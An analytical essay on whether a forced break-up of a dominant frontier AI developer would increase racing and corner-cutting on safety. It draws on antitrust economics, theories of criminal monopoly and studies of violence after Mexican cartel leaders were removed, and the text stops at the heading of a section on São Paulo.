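# Would Breaking Up a Dominant Frontier AI Developer Intensify Dangerous Racing?

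## Break-ups, racing and the comparison with criminal organisations

A break-up, or forced divestiture, is a legal order that splits a company into separately owned companies or makes it sell part of itself. Governments use break-ups against companies that dominate a market. The US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. The milder alternative is a conduct remedy, which orders a company to change how it behaves but leaves it whole. A US judge largely chose this approach for Google's search business in 2025. The usual test for both remedies is whether customers end up with better products at lower prices.

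That test does not account for safety when the company is a frontier AI developer, meaning one that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many researchers think such models could cause a catastrophe if companies build them carelessly. A break-up changes how many companies build them and how much pressure each is under to hurry.

Suppose one developer is a year ahead of everyone else. It has nearly finished a new model, and its safety staff want three more months to test it. The delay costs some revenue, but the company will still be nine months ahead. Now suppose a court had split this company in two the previous spring. Each successor received a copy of the model as it then stood, half the chips and half the researchers, and both now have a new model nearly ready. If one tests for three months, the other may release first, sign the large customers and hire away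 the best engineers. Managers at both companies know this, so either might decide to test for only three weeks.

A break-up could lead to racing, corner-cutting or both. Racing means developing AI faster than the developers would jointly choose, because each fears losing to a rival. Corner-cutting means spending less time, computing power or money on safety than a developer would without competitive pressure. The two often occur together, but a company can race by buying more chips without reducing its safety testing.

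The same break-up could also turn out well. Each successor has half the parent's computing power, so both may move more slowly than it did. The parent may never have used its lead for testing. Rivals a year behind, who were perhaps skimping on safety to catch up, may now have a slower leader to catch. We cannot tell from the hypothetical which of these effects is larger.

### Is a dominant developer likely?

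On the public evidence, no developer holds a lead of that kind in December 2026, though the possibility is something to plan for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models close to the top. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on its benchmark index, although Anthropic's did clearly better on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity skills was six to seven months. These comparisons cover only released models, and a company could be well ahead with a model that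 it keeps in-house.

Whether a dominant developer will emerge depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the standard example, because laying a second track beside the first is mostly waste. AI looks similar at first sight, because training a model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), also describe feedback loops that favour whoever is ahead. In the most familiar one, a better model attracts more users, whose data and money go into the next model, which attracts more users still.

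Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think this is mostly wrong. They argue that the size of a training bill means little until one compares it with the size of the market. By the estimates they cite, training GPT-5 cost OpenAI something like $1 billion, in a year when it expected revenue of more than $13 billion. Followers also pay far less than leaders. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million. (Critics replied that this figure omits the research behind the cheap training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that anyone can now repeat the run without repeating the research.)

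They expect this to continue because training costs have been halving about every eight months as methods improve, and because capability rises so slowly with computing power that achieving the best performance costs vastly more than coming close to it.

They say that technical change has largely ended the feedback loop through users' data. Developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Well-designed problems are the scarce input, and chat logs are almost irrelevant.

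This is a good reason to doubt that monopoly prices would last, but a weaker reason to doubt that one company could hold the frontier. A follower that releases a cheap near-equivalent six months later takes customers from the leader, but the leader is still six months ahead, and the most dangerous capabilities would presumably appear at the frontier first. The argument about users' data also leaves out another feedback loop. If a developer's models do much of its research, it could pull away from the others even without customers.

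### What concentration costs, and what it might buy

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that concentration in the AI industry can cause harms well beyond high prices. They divide the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and find that a handful of entrenched firms control the technologies on which the applications rest. Such a firm can overcharge, copy the products of businesses that depend on it, and favour its own products over theirs. If critical infrastructure relies on one company or one location, a failure there becomes a national security problem. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect concentration to widen inequality and to give a few firms outsized influence over public information and politics.

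Their remedies are less drastic than that list might suggest. They prefer rules that a regulator sets in advance to antitrust suits after the damage, and "structural separations" are one tool among several. In utility law, that phrase usually means keeping a company that runs one layer of an industry out of the neighbouring layers. The effect on racing depends greatly on what is split. Separating a cloud business from a model developer with the same owner leaves the number of frontier developers unchanged, while splitting the developer itself creates two teams that start from the same model and want the same customers.

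The main worry about such a cut is that a large company has more reason to be careful. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a paper otherwise about the dangers of monopoly, Vipra and Korinek suggest that concentration may let producers take more account of safety risks. As an invented example, suppose a rushed release earns a developer 10 but brings the whole AI industry expected losses of 30 through lost public trust and harsher rules. A sole developer would bear all 30, so it would wait. One of four equal developers would bear 7.5, so it would go ahead, and its rivals would bear the other 22.5. That 22.5 is part of a hazard externality, the share of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

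With the same numbers, a monopoly might achieve little. Most of the harm in a real catastrophe, say 1,000, would fall on the public. No developer, monopolist or not, takes that harm into account unless liability law or regulation makes it do so. A sole developer has a reason to protect its industry's reputation, but doing so protects people's lives only up to a point.

Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that innovation is fastest at a middling level of competition, where firms face rivals but can still profit from inventions. They suggest that today's market, with roughly four firms at the frontier and lower-priced followers close behind, may be near that optimum, and that the best policy for now may be to do nothing. They treat fast progress as a benefit. Someone who thinks the frontier is already moving too fast for safety work could accept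 their economics and conclude that this level of competition is about the worst possible. If the economics is right, splitting a monopolist would probably speed up progress at the frontier, while splitting one of several evenly matched rivals might slow it down.

### Why criminal groups are a comparison at all

Corporate break-ups are too rare to settle whether breaking up a dominant AI developer would intensify dangerous racing, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count. But governments have removed the leaders of dominant criminal organisations many times, on known dates, and researchers have counted the killings that followed. Several found that violence rose in Mexico.

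AI developers might face similar incentives to criminal groups. Criminal groups compete for a prize, the competition hurts people outside it, and no court will enforce a promise of restraint between them. AI developers in different countries have no common court either. The companies are lawful businesses selling things that people want, and the comparison is not a judgement of their character. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that governments keep pursuing the fragments of a criminal cartel after breaking it up, but want the successors of a broken-up company to do well.

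Half a century ago, economists were asking whether one large criminal group is better than many small ones. The best-known answer is James Buchanan's *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972). It is usually cited as 1973, when it was published in Rottenberg's *The Economics of Crime and Punishment*, the proceedings of a 1972 conference. Economists dislike monopolies because a monopolist sells less in order to charge more, but when the product is harmful, everyone else wants less of it sold.

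Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of an illegal drug at price P, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Competing gangs undercut one another until the price is 20, and they sell 80 units. A monopolist maximises its profit, (P − 20)(100 − P), by charging 60, and sells 40 units, half as many as the competing gangs.

Backhaus (1979), in *Defending organized crime?*, objected that a syndicate would also have lower costs. It can enforce agreements among criminals, who cannot go to court, and its size makes enforcement cheaper. If small gangs faced a cost of 60 per unit in the example, they would sell 40 units between them, while a syndicate with a cost of 10 would sell 45. A large AI developer also has economies of scale, in chips and research staff, so it is far from obvious that it would move more slowly than two companies formed by splitting it.

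For AI, a more basic objection is that the output is largely beneficial. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million users in early 2026, and most of their use harms no one. If each unit in the example causes harm h, the best quantity for society is 80 − h. The monopolist's 40 units are then better than the competitors' 80 only if h is above 20, which is the cost of supplying a unit. Harm that large is plausible for heroin but hard to believe for help with a spreadsheet.

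The risk of catastrophe depends on how fast a developer builds its next model and how carefully it checks that model, and not much on how many units it sells. A monopolist that sells a few queries at high prices could still train recklessly, and one that charges low prices could still test for a year. So the argument that a monopolist restricts output gives little reason, on its own, to fear a break-up.

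Another argument in Buchanan's essay applies better to AI developers. Past a certain point, extra police spending reduces crime by less and less, and it then helps if a few groups control crime, because the police can watch and control them more cheaply. Similarly, a regulator can inspect two developers more easily than ten. *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* (Sisk, 1982) complicates this analysis by accounting for police officers who sometimes work as suppliers to the criminals. The lawful counterpart is the political influence that worries Narechania and Sitaraman, since a company that is easy to watch may also be rich enough to influence its regulator.

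The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Crime and Economics*, came closest to the problem of racing. A lone hijacker may be tempted to kill a truck driver who could testify. The public outrage and extra policing then fall on the whole underworld, so the hijacker has little reason to care about them. A criminal monopoly would care, and could impose discipline. This is the same hazard externality as among software companies. Schelling called this "not a decisive argument" and doubted that it applied to every criminal trade. He also said that a trade association could impose this discipline as well as a monopoly could.

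The American Mafia seems to have worked in something like this way. Thompson (2024), in *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia*, describes members who had a perverse incentive to settle disputes violently, because each bore only part of the harm from the police investigation that followed. The organisation responded by creating a hierarchy of bosses with the authority to limit violence and a court system for disputes. If institutions like these restrained members, then the effect of a break-up depends on whether the institutions survive it.

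It is also unclear how often the kind of criminal monopolist these arguments assume exists. Peter Reuter's essay for the National Institute of Justice, *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), reports on gambling and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s, which most people assumed the Mafia controlled. Reuter and a colleague found many small, short-lived businesses. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed because it could not identify all of its competitors. Illegal firms stay small for reasons that do not hold back an AI company. They have no audited accounts to show a lender and no enforceable contracts, and every extra person who knows about the business is a potential informer.

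Reuter's cases suggest that the number of competitors is only part of what drives violence. In large parts of those New York markets, anyone could set up in business without facing threats, but in Chicago in the early years of Prohibition, bootleggers fought remarkably bloody battles to expand their markets, and a system of territorial franchises took years to emerge. Selling beer required bars and trucks, which rivals could attack and the winner could keep, while a telephone bookmaker had nothing similar to attack or seize. For AI, the incentive to race likewise depends partly on whether being first secures something that latecomers cannot get. Two successor companies have much less reason to rush if second place is nearly as good.

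*Gangs and Crime Deterrence* (Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain, 2006) formally models how enforcement affects the number of gangs. If that number is fixed, tougher enforcement reduces criminal output. But enforcement can also change the number of gangs, and under some conditions it leads to more gangs and more total crime. Mexico's campaign against its cartel leaders, which began in earnest after 2006, is the best case for testing whether something similar happens in practice.

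## What removing cartel leaders did to violence in Mexico

Until the 1990s, Mexican governments mostly tolerated drug traffickers and told them where they could operate. Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, describe the unwritten rules of that time. Traffickers respected one another's territory, asked permission before crossing it and did not sell drugs inside Mexico, and prosecutors looked the other way. In the 1980s Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, a former police officer, founded the Guadalajara Cartel with two partners. After the partners went to prison in 1985, he divided the cartel's territory among his associates, and after his own arrest in 1989 they became the independent heads of the Sinaloa, Tijuana, Juárez and Gulf cartels. (These groups are cartels only in name, since they do not agree on prices or limit output.)

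The old arrangement weakened as the party that had long ruled Mexico lost power. In December 2006, eleven days into his term, President Felipe Calderón declared war on the traffickers. He sent about 6,500 troops to Michoacán, and by 2011 about 45,000 were involved in the campaign. His government targeted cartel leaders, an approach known as the kingpin strategy, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of the 37 traffickers on its most-wanted list. It seized less cocaine and destroyed fewer drug crops than the previous government had.

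The national homicide rate fell at first. It began to rise in January 2008, the month the government captured Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, the first cartel leader removed in the campaign. By the end of 2010 the rate was 150% higher than before the campaign. Between 2007 and 2011 the number of major trafficking organisations grew from 6 to 16.

That timing alone proves little. Colombia was seizing more cocaine, which raised the price and gave traffickers more reason to fight over Mexican smuggling routes. The US ban on assault weapons had also lapsed in 2004. The president's defenders, including his former security spokesman Alejandro Poiré, argued that the government sent its forces to places where traffickers were already at war. If so, the violence led to the captures rather than the reverse.

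### Four ways a capture can lead to killings

Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, set out four mechanisms that could connect a capture to later killings. (The lead author is Gabriela Calderón, not the president.)

The most obvious way that removing a leader can increase violence is by starting a fight over who succeeds him. In 2009 marines killed a leader of the Beltrán Leyva Organisation. Its surviving commanders would not accept one another as boss, and remnants of the group were still fighting over territory years later.

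Rivals may also attack, because a cartel that has just lost its leader is easier to fight and may hold valuable territory, such as a port, a border crossing or a stretch of highway. Whoever controls such a place can smuggle drugs through it and charge others to do the same. In principle the two sides could avoid a war by making a deal, but no court would enforce it, and they may disagree about what the route is worth.

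A third possibility is that local gangs turn on the public. Moving drugs across a country takes cooperation among many local cells, and a boss who profits from that trade has some reason to stop them from robbing the neighbours. Without him, a cell may find that kidnapping and extortion pay better. The effect of removing a boss therefore depends on the boss. In Tijuana, one faction favoured kidnapping, while another, with business and political connections, preferred to stick to drugs. After the government arrested the head of the kidnapping faction in January 2010, the other faction regained control and restrained its men.

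Finally, a cartel may retaliate against the state. It might kill police officers or soldiers as a warning, or in the hope that the government will blame a rival and go after it instead.

Researchers can distinguish some of these better than others. Calderón and colleagues had too few records of attacks on the state to estimate retaliation. Fights between traffickers and the state accounted for less than 10% of deaths in the government's database of drug-related killings.

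Death certificates do not record whether a victim was a trafficker, so to detect predation on the public, they tested more than a million combinations of age and sex against the government's count of drug-related killings. Deaths of men aged 15 to 39 tracked that count best. They used deaths in that group to measure fighting among cartels, and deaths of everyone else to measure violence against the public. This method is crude because it counts a 45-year-old trafficker as a member of the public and a 20-year-old shopkeeper as a trafficker.

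Succession fights and attacks by rivals are harder to tell apart by who was killed, because both kill young men in the drug trade. The best evidence is geographic and comes from Melissa Dell's study of elections, described below.

### What happened where leaders fell

By Calderón and colleagues' count, the government captured or killed 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants (the regional commanders one rank below) between December 2006 and December 2010. These removals took place in 73 of Mexico's roughly 2,450 municipalities.

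The researchers made two comparisons. The first used only municipalities where the government removed somebody, and relied on the removals happening at different times. If soldiers caught a boss in one town in 2008 and in another in 2010, killings in the second town during 2009 suggest what would have happened in the first without a capture. The second comparison used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of places that had no captures. The researchers chose the weights so that the average followed the same path of homicides as the real town over the five and a half years before its capture.

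Both methods gave similar estimates. In the six months after a leader's removal, killings of young men in that municipality rose by 31% under the first method and 37% under the second. Killings of everyone else rose by 34% under both.

For months seven to twelve, Calderón and colleagues found no statistically significant increase, which does not show that the violence had stopped. For victims outside the young male group, killings were still an estimated 34% above normal in the synthetic control analysis, but the margin of error was so wide that the true increase could have been zero. The evidence in the first comparison came from only 13 municipalities, and the researchers had more than a year of later data for only 8 of the 18 removals.

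Violence also spread later to neighbouring municipalities. Killings of young men there hardly changed, but killings of everyone else rose by about 30% in the second half of the year. Calderón and colleagues think that discipline inside the cartels broke down slowly and that unsupervised cells then began attacking the public. The timing fits, but this is more of a reasonable guess than a finding because the measure of who counts as the public is crude.

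Removing lieutenants had different effects from removing leaders. It had no significant effect on violence in the municipality itself. But in neighbouring places with a port, an airport, a freight crossing or a border crossing, the government's count of killings among traffickers rose by 52% over six months, and killings of young men recorded on death certificates rose by 25%. A lieutenant runs the business in a particular area, so it makes sense that rivals would try to take over the most valuable places nearby.

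The main problem with all these estimates is that the government did not pick its targets at random. A cartel that is already splitting has more people willing to inform on its leader, so the estimates could attribute killings to the capture that would have happened anyway. Homicides in the captured leaders' municipalities were not rising faster than in the comparison places beforehand. That offers some reassurance, but it does not rule out the effect of something that happened at the same time as the capture, such as a large deployment of troops. Calderón and colleagues also left out Ciudad Juárez, where a fifth of all drug-related killings in the period took place, because it would have dominated the results. Including it made the estimated effects much larger.

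*How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (Phillips, 2015) reports what looks like a different sequence, in which violence falls briefly and then rises for longer. Phillips argues that losing a leader weakens a criminal group for a while, but because people still want drugs, the group fragments, new groups form to supply the market, and violence ends up higher. Phillips's data on Mexican organisations generally supported this.

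The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Phillips found an early fall in violence only when the government captured a mid-level leader alive. Neither study found an early fall after the removal of top leaders. In a separate article, published while Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán of the Sinaloa Cartel was on the run, Phillips wrote, "More often, capturing a kingpin causes violence to spike." The studies do disagree about mid-level leaders, for whom Calderón and colleagues found no significant local change. Phillips's results are also open to the same concern about reverse causation, since groups already in trouble may be more likely to lose leaders.

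### How far the violence spread

Most of a cartel's territory is far from where the police catch its leader. Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied what happened in the rest of that territory. They combined monthly homicide data from 2001 to 2010 with a map of where each cartel had operated between 2001 and 2006, which other researchers had built by searching online news and blogs.

The study covers five events, the first capture of a senior figure from each of the five cartels or alliances that existed when the campaign began. Two of those captured led their organisations and three were regional lieutenants. It includes only first captures because one capture can make the next more likely, which makes their effects hard to separate. As a result, each estimate includes the effects of any later captures that the first one set off.

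In the municipality where a cartel leader was captured, the homicide rate rose by 60 to 80% and stayed higher for at least a year. In neighbouring municipalities where the same cartel operated, it rose by about 28% in the first six months and 17% in the next six, though these estimates are imprecise. In neighbouring municipalities where the cartel did not operate, the rate did not clearly change, and if anything fell slightly.

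In municipalities where the captured leader's cartel operated but no capture had occurred nearby, homicides rose by 7% in the first six months, 9% in the next six and 18% after that. Nobody had raided those towns in search of the leader, so something about the condition of the cartel itself seems to have made them more violent.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo calculate that the five captures led to 11,626 additional homicides between 2007 and 2010, about 17% of all homicides in that period. In their checks, homicides did not start rising before the captures, and leaving out any one cartel did not change the conclusion. The increase fell mostly on men of working age, as one would expect from fighting among traffickers. Domestic violence and infant deaths did not change, so these places were not simply getting worse in every respect. Military operations alone did not seem to explain the increase, since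 homicides jumped at the start of only one of the nine large state operations, and a capture followed that one within weeks.

Still, there were only five events, four of them in 2008. Anything else that affected cartel territory that year, such as higher cocaine prices, could have influenced the estimates, although the researchers controlled for changes common to a whole state and for time since the campaign began. Homicides rose immediately where the Juárez Cartel operated, but did not rise for about half a year in Gulf Cartel territory. I would not rely on the 80% figure, because it describes a handful of municipalities, but the spread of violence across cartel territory is hard to dismiss.

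### A test based on close elections

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, avoided the problem of non-random captures by studying close elections. Mexican mayors appoint the municipal police chief, and mayors from the president's party, the PAN, were more willing to help with federal operations. Luck plays a large part in whether a PAN candidate wins or loses by one percentage point, so towns where the candidate narrowly won can fairly be compared with towns where the candidate narrowly lost.

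Dell studied 152 municipalities where the PAN had won or lost an election by five percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008. The municipalities it won and those it lost were similar on 25 measures, including income, population and distance from the United States. Their overall homicide rates had also been similar for 17 years.

Over the three-year term after the elections, municipalities where the PAN narrowly won averaged about 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 residents than those where it narrowly lost. In a city of 300,000 people, that is about a hundred extra deaths a year. Compared with the period before the election, drug-related killings doubled where the PAN narrowly lost and rose to five and a half times their earlier level where it narrowly won. The gap did not close when the next mayors took office. In a larger sample that ran to 2010, Dell found 27 extra homicides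 per 100,000 in the first year.

This study also has the best evidence on who was fighting. Where a major cartel held a municipality next to a rival's territory, a PAN victory led to about 31 extra drug-related homicides per 100,000. Where the neighbours were allies, the estimate was 9, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In places with only a local gang, or no known drug trade, it was close to zero. Succession fights should break out wherever a cartel loses senior people, whether or not a rival is next door. So attacks by rivals probably account for most of the increase, though succession fights may have added some.

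The effect was also larger near the US border, where territory is more valuable to smugglers. According to Dell, cartels fight over a town during a police crackdown because crackdowns end, and a cartel that takes the town can expect to profit from it for years afterwards. The cartels may also have underestimated how long the fighting would last.

Crackdowns also moved some of the violence elsewhere. Dell modelled the cheapest road routes from drug-producing areas to the United States and predicted how they would shift to avoid towns that had narrowly elected a PAN mayor. When a predicted new route ran through a municipality, the monthly chance of a drug-related killing there rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

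Dell measured the effect of having a PAN mayor, not of removing a cartel leader. Arrests of senior traffickers were about twice as common after narrow PAN victories, but they were still rare, and clashes between police and criminals also increased. The results therefore concern cartels under heavy pressure, many of which still had their leaders.

Another limit is that the result depends heavily on a few places. *Does cracking down on drug trafficking organization inadvertently cause violence to increase?*, a short replication using Dell's elections and all homicides, shows that 11 of the 15 most violent municipalities after the elections were in the state of Chihuahua, where the federal government was running a major military operation whichever party governed the municipality. Without Chihuahua, the estimate for the full term drops from 57 extra homicides per 100,000 to 36 and is no longer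 statistically significant. The replication concludes that Dell probably overstated the effect.

That may be right about the size, but an estimate of 36 with a standard error of 28 is consistent with both no effect and the original 57, so dropping Chihuahua mainly makes the answer less certain. The same replication found a large effect in municipalities with cartels and none in those without, as Dell's explanation predicts.

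### Where the new groups came from

All of these researchers counted deaths. Criminal groups are harder to count because small gangs split, rename themselves and threaten the reporters who cover them. A hand count from posts on Borderland Beat, an anonymous citizen-journalism blog that has covered the drug war since 2009, gives 473 named groups between mid-2009 and October 2020. Nine were major cartels, 177 were cells working for a larger cartel, 93 had broken away from one, and 171 had no known connection to a larger group. The remaining 23 had no identifiable location.

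Combining this count with US sanctions lists, which name the most prominent traffickers, shows that after a cartel lost a kingpin, the number of groups rose in the municipalities where that cartel had operated. Some of the additional groups were new, mainly splinters and cells, and others were existing groups that had moved in.

New profits seem mainly to draw in existing criminal groups, whereas the loss of a leader seems to help create new ones. Mexico began to remove fuel subsidies in 2010 and fully freed prices in 2017, which made it more profitable to tap a pipeline and sell the stolen petrol cheaply. As prices rose, municipalities with more pipeline attracted more criminal groups. These were mostly existing groups expanding into new places, though a few unaffiliated gangs may also have formed.

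The first half of that conclusion is less certain than the second. The number of major cartels in the affected municipalities was already rising before the removals, so leaders may be easier to remove when their cartel faces rivals. The counts also rely on an anonymous blog's reports, and inaccurate reports would inflate them.

The state of Sonora shows how the causes can overlap. It was Sinaloa Cartel territory until Guzmán's arrest and extradition, when his sons and one of his lieutenants fought over the succession. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel, Mexico's other dominant trafficking group, and a smaller organisation from Caborca then moved in. Guzmán's removal had led to a succession fight, attacks by outsiders and a larger number of groups, and no one could say how many of the later deaths each had caused.

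### Sinaloa and Jalisco since 2024

Ismael Zambada, who led the Sinaloa Cartel with Guzmán, avoided prison for decades until US agents arrested him near El Paso in July 2024. Zambada said one of Guzmán's sons had kidnapped him and flown him across the border. In September, Zambada's followers went to war with the Chapitos, the faction led by Guzmán's sons. The fighting has killed well over a thousand people, many in and around Culiacán.

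If Zambada's account is right, the cartel had already divided before the arrest, and one side used the arrest against the other. The succession war that the capture seems to have caused would then have been partly under way already. A statistical study that treated the capture as an outside shock would attribute the whole conflict to it and miss the reverse causation that Poiré had in mind.

The second case began on 22 February 2026, when Mexican forces, with support from US intelligence, killed Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, the head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. An initial wave of retaliation followed, and many observers expected worse. Wired-Gov's *The Limits of Decapitation* noted that attacks on cartel leaders in Latin America have tended to fragment the cartels and cause violence while leaving the drug trade intact. Lawfare cited the findings of Calderón and colleagues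 and of Phillips.

Nine months later the cartel had not broken up. In June the security minister, Omar García Harfuch, said that it still had its regional leaders (Corona, 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). Oseguera had personally been its link to the Chapitos, and *Harfuch revela quién es la pieza más fuerte del CJNG* (ejecentral, 2026) indicates that the alliance ended with his death. According to the same report, the regional commanders kept well-defined territories, and Juan Carlos Valencia, said to be Oseguera's stepson, was among the strongest.

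*Six months without El Mencho in Mexico* (Ferri, 2026) described a continuing government offensive against the cartel and the capture of several other senior figures, which raised doubts about how well the cartel could reorganise. In October, *Descartan en EU fractura de CJNG, tras muerte de ‘El Mencho’* (Vanguardia, 2026) reported that analysts in the United States thought the cartel was somewhat weaker but had not split. In November, *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) described it as still active in the state of Guerrero and looking for local allies.

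So far, Jalisco does not fit the pattern in which removing a leader fragments the cartel. It is much less clear whether it fits the pattern for homicides. Yberry (2026), in *¿Qué tanto influye la muerte de "Mencho" en la reducción de violencia*, says that crime in Jalisco fell after Oseguera's death and connects this to the cartel's reorganisation. The article appeared in Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so I give it little weight. Even an accurate figure for one state would leave out the cartel's territory elsewhere, and killings might have been falling anyway. A proper test would compare affected municipalities with similar ones, as the earlier studies did. It would also need more time, because Phillips argues that the rise comes after the first effects have passed.

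### Losing a leader and gaining competitors

Like the removal of cartel leaders in Mexico, breaking up a company would increase the number of independent groups, each weaker than the original. But it would not cause a violent fight over leadership, because each successor company would normally have a chief executive and a board from its first day. How far the Mexican evidence applies therefore depends on how much of the violence came from the increase in groups.

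The Mexican studies cannot be used to directly separate the effect of removing leaders on violence from the effect of cartels splitting. Cartels lost leaders and multiplied during the same years, and either change could cause the other. To separate the effects, a researcher would want to compare cartels that lost a leader but stayed whole with cartels that split in an orderly way and kept their leaders.

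Timing helps distinguish the effect of losing a leader from the effect of fragmentation. Losing a leader should cause violence quickly, especially near the centre of the organisation, while new groups take time to form and can fight anywhere their territories meet. The six-month rise that Calderón and colleagues found in the places where leaders fell therefore looks more like the effect of losing a leader. The slower rise in distant territory, from 7% to 18% in Lindo and Padilla-Romo's estimates, looks more like fragmentation, as does the longer-term increase that Phillips found. If this reading is right, the largest local percentages are the wrong ones to apply to a break-up. But rivals could also have spent a year testing a weakened cartel that was still intact, which would produce the same slow rise.

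Senior arrests were rare in the municipalities Dell studied, but violence still rose a great deal, mainly where a weakened cartel had a hostile neighbour. This suggests that a group can become a target without losing its leader, and that the number of groups matters less than whether a weak group with something worth taking has a strong rival nearby.

Mexico also had something closer to an orderly break-up, when Félix Gallardo gave his associates defined territories that they later ran as separate cartels. The 1990s were less stable than the 1980s, but the national homicide rate was steady from 2001 to 2006, at about 0.8 per 100,000 people a month, while several large cartels shared the country. Having several cartels did not by itself produce violence on the scale seen after 2008. However, official protection and informal agreements had helped keep the peace, and the successors to a broken-up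 company might have no equivalent.

Jalisco may eventually provide the opposite comparison, a cartel that lost its leader but did not split. If careful data show that killings there stayed level, fragmentation would look like the more important cause of Mexico's earlier violence, and the parallel with breaking up an AI developer would be more worrying. If killings rose even though the cartel held together, the loss of a leader would explain more of the violence, and a break-up need not remove a company's leader.

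## When splitting or weakening a criminal group did not raise violence

Some criminal groups have lost their leaders, or shared a city with hundreds of rivals, without going to war. Lettieri's *Kingpin Strategy*, a short review of research on Mexico, lists four circumstances that seem to matter: whether the government arrests a leader or kills him, how senior he is, whether he has an established successor, and how far the groups have already split. The evidence for these is uneven. Two cities outside Mexico suggest that it may matter more whether anyone remains who can stop the other groups from fighting.

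### Arrests, deputies and successors

According to Lettieri, killing leaders results in more violence than arresting them. Phillips found that violence fell at first after arrests but not after killings. This suggests that an arrest may reduce violence for a while, but it does not show that killing a leader causes more violence in the long run. A leader who dies in a raid also probably had gunmen around him who were ready to fight, so his cartel might have been heading for a war anyway.

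*El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox* (García-Ponce, 2026) offers one explanation for the pause. An arrested leader may keep some influence from prison, which can delay a fight over the succession, while a death removes his authority at once. If this is right, the effect of removing a leader depends on whether he can still give orders, so imprisoning him abroad should have much the same effect as killing him. The Sinaloa Cartel's wars after it lost Guzmán and then Zambada to US custody loosely fit this explanation, but two episodes in one cartel are very weak evidence.

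The evidence on removing mid-level leaders conflicts. Phillips wrote that the Mexican government seemed to have become smarter by concentrating on them, but Calderón and colleagues found more killings near ports and border crossings after lieutenants were removed. Both could be right, because a boss who is still in charge can prevent a fight over the job by appointing a new lieutenant, but he may not be able to stop rivals from attacking the most valuable places in the meantime.

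Lettieri also mentions research in which violence hardly changed when a leader had an established successor. This is plausible, but a successor may not inherit the loyalty of allied groups. RUSI's *The Kingpin Strategy*, a commentary from a British security think tank, points out that small groups allied with a cartel may be loyal to a particular person rather than the cartel. Genevieve Kotarska, one of its two authors, similarly said in OCCRP's *The Kingpin Fallacy* that the relative peace a powerful criminal group can provide depends on strong leadership, which the kingpin strategy undermines.

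The Jalisco New Generation Cartel is the best recent example of a group that survived the loss of its leader. Days after Oseguera's death, García-Ponce described the cartel as a network of semi-autonomous regional franchises. Their commanders were used to running their own territories and might prefer securing them to fighting one another for the top position. By November, they seem to have done roughly that. A clear successor may matter less in such a cartel because the successor would inherit less.

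It is hard to say how much the succession itself prevented violence. A cartel with an obvious heir is probably more disciplined than one without, and that discipline might have kept it peaceful. Cartels also split without government action, and Lettieri cites work by Laura Atuesta and coauthors showing that cartels with different leadership structures tend to split in different ways.

### Does further splitting eventually stop adding violence?

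The most surprising claim in Lettieri's review is that, beyond some threshold, further fragmentation may not increase violence.

The economics of contests gives a reason to expect something similar. Suppose n equally strong gangs fight over a smuggling route worth V, and each gang's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on fighting. If each gang spends whatever is best for itself given what the others spend, together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Two gangs spend half the value of the route, three spend two-thirds, and ten spend 90%. Going from one gang to two raises total spending by half the route's value, while going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 1% of that value. Each added gang still raises spending in this model, but eventually the increases would be too small to detect in homicide data.

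Some evidence suggests that the first step, from one group to more than one, matters. *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of Mexico by Castillo and colleagues. When a shortage of Colombian cocaine raised the profits from smuggling, homicides increased in places with more than one cartel.

Evidence that violence stops rising beyond some number of groups is harder to find. Atuesta and Ponce (2017) found that interventions by Mexican security forces increased the number of criminal organisations, which led to more violence. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, found that Mexican municipalities tend to become more violent as they host more groups, though this could partly be because violence causes groups to split.

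An average relationship of this kind could still hide a threshold. Finding one requires a separate estimate for each number of groups, and *The Dose Response of Criminal Groups* (2023) points out that the conventional statistical method does not produce estimates that can be interpreted this way. The contest model makes it plausible that violence levels off as the number of groups grows, but Lettieri says only that violence "may not" increase, and it would be unwise to assume that another split would do no harm in a place with many gangs.

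Mexico's recent history suggests that relations between the largest criminal groups may matter more for violence than the total number of groups. Vision of Humanity's *Cartel Fragmentation and Mexico's Prospects for Peace* reports that peacefulness improved by 5.1% in 2025, the largest annual gain since its index of Mexican states began. The country still had many armed groups, but the dominant ones appeared to have reached an equilibrium, which events have since disrupted. The index combines several measures, so the gain does not mean that killings fell by 5.1%.

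### São Paulo, where one group took over

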